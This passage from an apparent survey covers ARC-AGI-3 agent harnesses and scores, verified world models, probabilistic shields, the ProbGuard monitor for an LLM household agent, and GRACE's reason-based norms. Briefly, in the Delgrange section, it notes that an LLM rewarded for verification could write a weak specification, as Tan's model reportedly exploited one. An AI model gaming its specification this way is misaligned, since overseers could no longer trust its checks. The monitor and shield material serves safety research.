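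Other kinds of world model seem to learn more slowly. In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) counted how many times a model has to see a rule at work before it can predict the effect. They used recordings of people playing 20 of the public games and looked only at the cells each rule changes, because copying the previous frame gets 98.8% of all cells right. A small neural network that kept training during play learned half of the 69 rules within 36 occurrences and 62% within 100, where "learned" means an average accuracy of at least 70%. An LLM that read the record as text and predicted the next frame without writing code learned less than half as many. The LLM, Qwen3.8-Flash, was fairly small, so a stronger one might do better.

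OPINE-World, which Courtis, Li and Sanner introduced in 2026, addresses exploration more directly. One agent plays while another writes the program, which describes the game in terms of objects. According to Skoutnev and colleagues, a Bayesian estimate of "ontology error" guides what the playing agent explores. The ontology is the system's account of what kinds of objects exist, so the agent should explore objects it may have misunderstood. In the block example, it would presumably go to the block early. However, OPINE-World works out the goal only after completing a first level, so it has to complete that level without a hypothesis about the goal.

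Twin scored 93.3 on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol, and OPINE-World scored 78.4 with Claude Opus 4.8. The difference in models makes it hard to compare their methods of exploration. On one game with a hidden countdown, Twin scored 32.7 and OPINE-World scored 84.0. Twin's program predicts the next frame from the current one alone, so it cannot represent a countdown that no frame shows. Twin spent 647 actions on one level of this game.

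### Whether a strong agent needs an explicit model

The case against these systems is that a capable general agent already learns a game's rules if it can remember what it has worked out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) provides some of the evidence. In the official harness at the time, the model lost its private reasoning after every action and had to interpret the game again from only its past moves and brief notes. Once the conversation grew too long, it also lost the oldest moves.

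OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep the model's reasoning from turn to turn and the other to summarise old material instead of deleting it, which OpenAI calls compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model wrote about a sixth as much text and had no instructions to build a world model. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%, because the human figure for a level excludes people who never completed it.

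The Decoder reported that Chollet accepted such settings as fair because any user of OpenAI's interface can turn them on. The same article ranked the 38.3% above Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. That comparison is not valid, because ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the 30.2% as a verified score, and the official leaderboard uses only the harder semi-private games.

GPT-5.6 Sol is also the model that most groups used over the summer, which makes it possible to compare approaches on the same 25 public games:

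| Setup with GPT-5.6 Sol | Must the agent write a simulator? | Public-game score |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness | no | 13.3 |
| OpenAI's two settings | no | 38.3 |
| Codex without Twin's harness | no | 61.1 |
| Prime Agent | no | 78.3 |
| Text version from the July study | no | 92.3–96.0 |
| Twin | yes | 93.3 |
| Schema | yes | 95.4 |
| Verification version from the July study | yes | 98.8–99.0 |

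Prime Agent lets the model rewrite its own instructions, memory and tools during a game. Schema is a harness with a loop much like Twin's. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Schema's developers, Zeng, Wang and colleagues, used more reasoning to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which inflates the average.

Skoutnev and colleagues credit their harness with the rise from 61.1 to 93.3. But the text version from the July study reached 92.3 with the same model at the same effort, so most of the rise does not depend on a simulator. Something simpler may explain it, such as a script that keeps prompting the agent to update its notes and continue. Skoutnev and colleagues also compare their 93.3 with a score of 7.8 for the model playing directly, but 7.8 is its semi-private score, and the public equivalent is 13.3.

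Twin, OPINE-World and Rodionov's two agents have no published results on held-out games, but there are many for general models. ARC Prize now tests general models in two ways. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The table gives scores on the semi-private games.

| Model | Released (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
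|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the newer scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but the gap between this and the model's Standard score suggests that it used the Provider Adapter.

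A model can therefore solve nearly all the held-out games without being required to write a simulator. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". At maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human figure on 96% of levels. The better memory also reduced the cost of testing, from about $26,000 for the 62.7% run to about $19,000 for the 99.9% run. These results are strong evidence that an agent does not need a separate, verified program to learn an unfamiliar game efficiently. They also leave almost no room for such a program to raise the best models' scores on this benchmark.

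Weaker models have more to gain. The ARC Prize competition requires entries to run offline on limited hardware, and Faisal reports that the winner scored 72.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model. Its agents test ideas with short batches of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. These files form an explicit model of the game, though not a complete simulator. Frieder attributes the result to many choices working together, including the model's training, so the score doesn't show how much the files contributed.

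The strongest models also write down explicit rules when they can. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra took notes in a compact notation it invented, recording the positions of objects, the effects of each control and the steps of its plan. ARC Prize describes these notes as a symbolic world model. In a separate ARC Prize test, the model could run code in PRO-LONG, a harness that does not prompt it to build a world model. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. It then added a fourth, `sync_state.py`, to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

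## Proposals to use learned symbolic models as safeguards

A warehouse robot that is wrong about where forklifts drive could injure someone, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 agent that is wrong about whether a block will move only wastes a few turns. The robot's operator therefore needs to know how far to trust what the robot has learned. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond Static Environments* (Delgrange, February 2026) proposes agents that keep checking how far they can trust what they have learned. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

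### Learning a model and verifying it

Delgrange's example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse without hitting workers or other robots. The proposed loop has five parts:

1. **Specify.** A formula states the task, such as "eventually deliver and always avoid collisions", and a program converts it into a reward.
2. **Learn.** The robot practises and trains a model to predict the results of its actions.
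3. **Abstract.** The robot compresses this model into symbolic states, such as "in the main corridor with a worker nearby", and the probabilities of moving between them.
4. **Verify.** A model checker, which is a program that calculates how likely a specification is to hold in such a model, examines the robot's behaviour policy. If the result is too low, the robot changes the behaviour policy or collects more data.
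5. **Revise.** The robot compares the model's predictions with what happens and updates its estimate of how reliable the model is.

Suppose the robot finds a shortcut that it has rarely used. Its model predicts a safe trip only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there. The verifier should mark this route as uncertified until the robot has more data.

If a corridor is blocked, an LLM would revise the specification and write a new world model in a formal language. The model checker would look for counterexamples, the LLM would correct its program, and the robot would try the resulting behaviour policy. Over time, the agent would build a "foundation world model", a lasting collection of verified parts that it could reuse for new tasks.

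Researchers have built versions of several components, but not the whole loop:

| Component | What exists | What Delgrange proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards from specifications | Translations from temporal logic, and reward machines such as ARM-FM's | Rewards that stay easy to learn from and verify as tasks change |
| Verification during learning | Shields and safe policy improvement, usually for small or well-understood environments | A verifier that guides learning in open environments |
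| Reliable abstraction | Limits on the error of a symbolic model, usually for fixed data | Limits that the agent updates as it explores |
| Models written by an LLM | Programs and planning models like those in earlier sections | A complete loop with a probabilistic model checker |

Safe policy improvement accepts a new behaviour policy only if it would be better under every model that fits the data. *Deep SPI* (2025), which Delgrange co-wrote, extends this idea to neural networks. On Atari games, its algorithm matched and often beat PPO. But it guarantees improvement only in reward, and the paper leaves shielding to future work.

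Delgrange acknowledges that the LLM's programs may be inconsistent, that repeated verification may be slow, and that errors in the model or specification could build up. The proposal to reward the LLM for successful verification is also risky because, if the LLM writes the specification too, it can earn the reward by writing a weak one, much as Tan's model exploited the weak specification about cowbells.

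### Probabilistic shielding

A shield is a program that uses a model of the environment to block dangerous actions. The classical version blocks any action that could lead to a bad state, however unlikely. In a busy warehouse, this might keep a robot from moving at all. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) proposes a shield that blocks an action only if its probability of leading to a bad state is too far above that of the safest available action.

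Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a fixed limit:

```
allow action a  if
    P(no violation in the next h steps,
      taking a now and the safest actions afterwards)  ≥  1 − θ
```

In most experiments, θ was 5% and *h* was 100 steps. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows the safest action and any that are nearly as safe.

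The shield can miss dangers more than *h* steps ahead. In one test, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, the agent learned to take the risky road, and 40.1% of its trips were unsafe, compared with none when the shield looked ahead 100 steps.

This shield also lets small risks add up, because it ignores risks the agent has already taken. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that standard probabilistic shields therefore don't limit the total risk. They also prove that no shield of the usual kind can guarantee such a limit while allowing every safe behaviour policy.

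For example, suppose the total risk of a collision must not exceed 10%. A dispatcher sends the robot to aisle A or aisle B with equal probability, and each aisle has a safe route and a shortcut with a 20% risk of a collision. Taking the shortcut in only one of the aisles is acceptable, since the total risk is 0.5 × 20% = 10%, but taking it in both gives a total risk of 20%. When the robot is about to take the shortcut in A, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in B. It must therefore either allow both shortcuts, which is unsafe, or block at least one, which rules out an acceptable behaviour policy.

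*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having the agent divide up a risk budget in advance. The robot could assign a budget of 20% to aisle A and 0% to aisle B before it knows where it is going. The shield can then allow every safe behaviour policy, because it has the agent's plan for using the budget.

### Shields with learned probabilities

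All of these calculations need probabilities, which an agent in a new environment has to estimate. Brorholt and colleagues' shield represents them as intervals. If an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. As the agent gathers data, the intervals narrow and the shield changes.

A cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and choose any action at random. This helps the agent learn but leaves it without full protection during training.

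In the most dangerous test, the agent visited checkpoints near a gravity well. Without a shield, it learned a behaviour policy that was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. With the learned shield, about 4% were unsafe, similar to the 4.5% with a shield given the true probabilities. But the agent's reward was only 8.3 with the learned shield, compared with 19.9 with the other.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found that shields based on single best estimates of the probabilities can violate the safety limit. Their own shield uses a range that contains the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence, and takes the worst values in that range, so its safety guarantee holds with the same confidence. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues try to avoid needing a full model by learning to estimate whether a whole sequence of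 actions will finish safely. This made training considerably safer in simulated navigation tasks.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to an LLM agent doing household tasks in a simulator. Its monitor describes each situation with a few predicates, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It uses recorded traces to estimate how often one situation leads to another, then calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe. If that probability falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

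| Monitor | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

A warning preserved far more of the agent's usefulness than stopping it at the same threshold, but left more unsafe behaviour. The monitor learned from only 30 traces per task, but it would have needed between 530 and 100,000 to guarantee with 95% confidence that its estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true probabilities. The results show that a rough model can be useful, but they don't guarantee that its estimates are accurate.

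### How much 300 successes prove

A proof about a learned model applies to the world only as far as the model is accurate. Suppose the warehouse robot has crossed a corridor 300 times without a collision and concludes that crossing is safe. If the true chance of a collision is *p* per crossing, the chance of 300 crossings without one is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this equals 5%:

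```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

chance of a collision in the next 100 crossings:
1 − (1 − 0.0099)^100 ≈ 0.63
```

The collision rate could therefore be as high as about 1%, in which case the chance of at least one collision in 100 crossings would be 63%. This is not a forecast, since the true rate may be zero. It is the highest risk that the evidence doesn't rule out at this level of confidence. Reducing it takes a lot of data:

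| Trials without a failure | Upper limit per step | Upper limit over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, the risk is the same every time, and the robot notices every failure. Three hundred crossings during one quiet night shift would be weak evidence of safety on a busy morning. The calculation also assumes that someone chose the rule before looking at the data. An agent that tests many rules and keeps those without exceptions will retain some bad ones by luck. Of 100 rules that each fail 1% of the time, about five would pass 300 trials. WALL-E 2.0 puts its learned checks through this kind of selection.

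Fewer trials may be enough in a game where the same action in the same state always has the same result. One success then establishes what the action does in that state, provided the agent's predicates capture everything that affects the result.

If the warehouse later sends forklifts through the corridor, the limit on risk estimated from the 300 earlier crossings no longer applies. At a collision rate of 1%, the robot would make 100 crossings on average before the first collision revealed the change. Delgrange's continuous checking could give an earlier warning because the model also predicts harmless events, such as how often a forklift appears, but the robot would still need time to collect the evidence. Brorholt and colleagues' shield would have a further problem because it assumes a fixed environment and a complete list of possible transitions, and the forklifts might add new transitions.

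LEANGUARD's guarantee also depends on assumptions, but people can inspect its rules and the database it reads. They can't inspect a corridor's future traffic.

### What happens and what is permitted

More data can make predictions more reliable, but data alone can't show what an agent is allowed to do. The airline's cancellation tool also accepts forbidden calls, so even 30,000 successful cancellations without customers' consent would be no evidence that the airline permits them.

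Penalties don't fully solve the problem. An agent might learn that changing a flight costs $50, but the charge could be an ordinary fee or a fine for breaking a rule. The agent may pay a fee whenever the change is worth the money, but it shouldn't make the change at all if the charge is a fine. The payments look the same, so someone has to tell the agent whether the change is allowed. Watching employees has a similar limitation, because they may routinely ignore some rules.

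The shields and monitors in this section also get their norms from people. In ProbGuard, experts define which states are unsafe, and the traces only show how likely the agent is to reach them. Delgrange's proposal is less clear about where norms come from, because the LLM may revise specifications using the agent's experience. A blocked corridor is a good reason to drop a requirement to use it, but not to drop the requirement to avoid collisions. The proposal doesn't specify which requirements the LLM must not change.

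### GRACE: norms as reasons

An agent can still learn norms if people tell it when it has acted wrongly and why. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, January 2026) proposes an architecture for this. A moral module works out which kinds of action are permissible, the original agent chooses how to act within those limits, and a guard checks the chosen action before it runs. A moral advisor, such as a person or an expert committee, reviews the agent's behaviour.

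GRACE represents norms as reasons, which are rules that usually apply but can give way to stronger ones. Jahn and colleagues' example is a hypothetical LLM therapy assistant that starts with the first two of these rules:

```
1. X is private information       → protect X
2. the patient expresses wish X   → follow X
3. harm X is foreseeable          → report X
```

A patient tells the assistant that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Only rule 1 applies, because the patient's location is private, so the assistant does nothing. The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module then adds rule 3 and gives it priority over rule 1.

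| Situation | Rules that apply | What GRACE permits |
|---|---|---|
| First message, before the correction | 1 | Protecting the patient's location |
| Same message, after the correction | 1 and 3 | Reporting the danger |
| Patient also asks the assistant not to intervene | 1, 2 and 3 | Reporting the danger or following the patient's wish |

In the last case, rules 2 and 3 conflict and neither has priority, so the LLM decides. If it chooses to report the danger, the guard checks that the LLM is calling an emergency number.

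Jahn and colleagues use this example to explain the design and have not yet evaluated the full system. They cite two prototypes, one for reinforcement learning and one for LLMs. The approach began with *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024), which proposed generating a shield from reasons and improving it through feedback on individual cases.

In the master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) tested the idea in a simulated world. An agent had to deliver a package across a narrow bridge without pushing anyone off, and rescue people who fell into the water. It learned these obligations from feedback and acted on them. The feedback came from a program with fixed rules. The experiment shows that an agent can learn norms from a consistent teacher, but it didn't test learning from people,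 who may disagree or give incomplete reasons.

One objection to GRACE is that it leaves the hardest decisions to the LLM. Jahn and colleagues see some value in this, because an LLM can weigh how serious the danger is. But when the patient asks the assistant not to intervene, the rules permit it to do nothing, so whether it intervenes depends on the LLM's tendencies. The advisor could add another priority, but perhaps only after someone has been harmed.

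The priorities are also crude. After one correction, reporting foreseeable harm always outranks privacy, even if the harm is a possible bruise and the information is a medical diagnosis. Dargasz discusses the related objection that this kind of reasoning neglects consequences and their probabilities. Developers could write narrower rules, but learning those would require more cases.

The guard also has a grounding problem. Checking a telephone number is easy, but determining whether a message to a patient "protects privacy" is much harder. Jahn and colleagues accept that some of these checks may be only probabilistic. With GRACE, people can see which reason led to a bad decision and correct it, which is difficult when the norms are hidden in a neural network.

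### Giving the agent its rules in advance

Jahn and colleagues argue that nobody can write a complete set of rules in advance for an agent that faces as many situations as a therapist does. Rombach and colleagues start from the opposite case in their June 2026 agenda for regulated business processes. They point out that a drug manufacturer already has regulations, written procedures and formal models of its workflows. The agent doesn't need to discover these rules, but the company has to put them into a form that controls what the agent can do.

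For example, when a batch of raw material is contaminated, the process model at first allows only certain steps. At the step for classifying severity, a program gives the LLM the incident report and the relevant procedures, and accepts only "minor", "major" or "critical" as an answer. If the answer is "critical", notifying the regulator becomes mandatory. If the answer breaks a constraint, the LLM has to try again. Otherwise, the process model determines the next step, so the LLM can't skip an approval.

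The agent would still learn from experience, but mainly about facts. Rombach and colleagues want it to build a record of past cases that connects suppliers, causes and corrective measures, so it can learn which measures worked. The record might show that a certain supplier often delivers contaminated material, but it would not change the rule that whoever investigates a problem cannot also approve the solution.

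The LLM may still choose the wrong severity, so Rombach and colleagues would refer uncertain cases to a person. Companies also need a reliable way to translate regulations into exact constraints, especially when several sets of regulations apply at once. Rombach and colleagues describe this problem as unsolved. They have not yet shown that the overall design is practical, and they expect it to be too complicated for low-risk work.

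Rombach and colleagues suggest that companies without a formal model of their processes first reconstruct one, which software can do from records of past work. But if employees often skipped a required approval, the reconstructed model might show it as optional, so someone who knows the rules would have to check the model before an agent used it.
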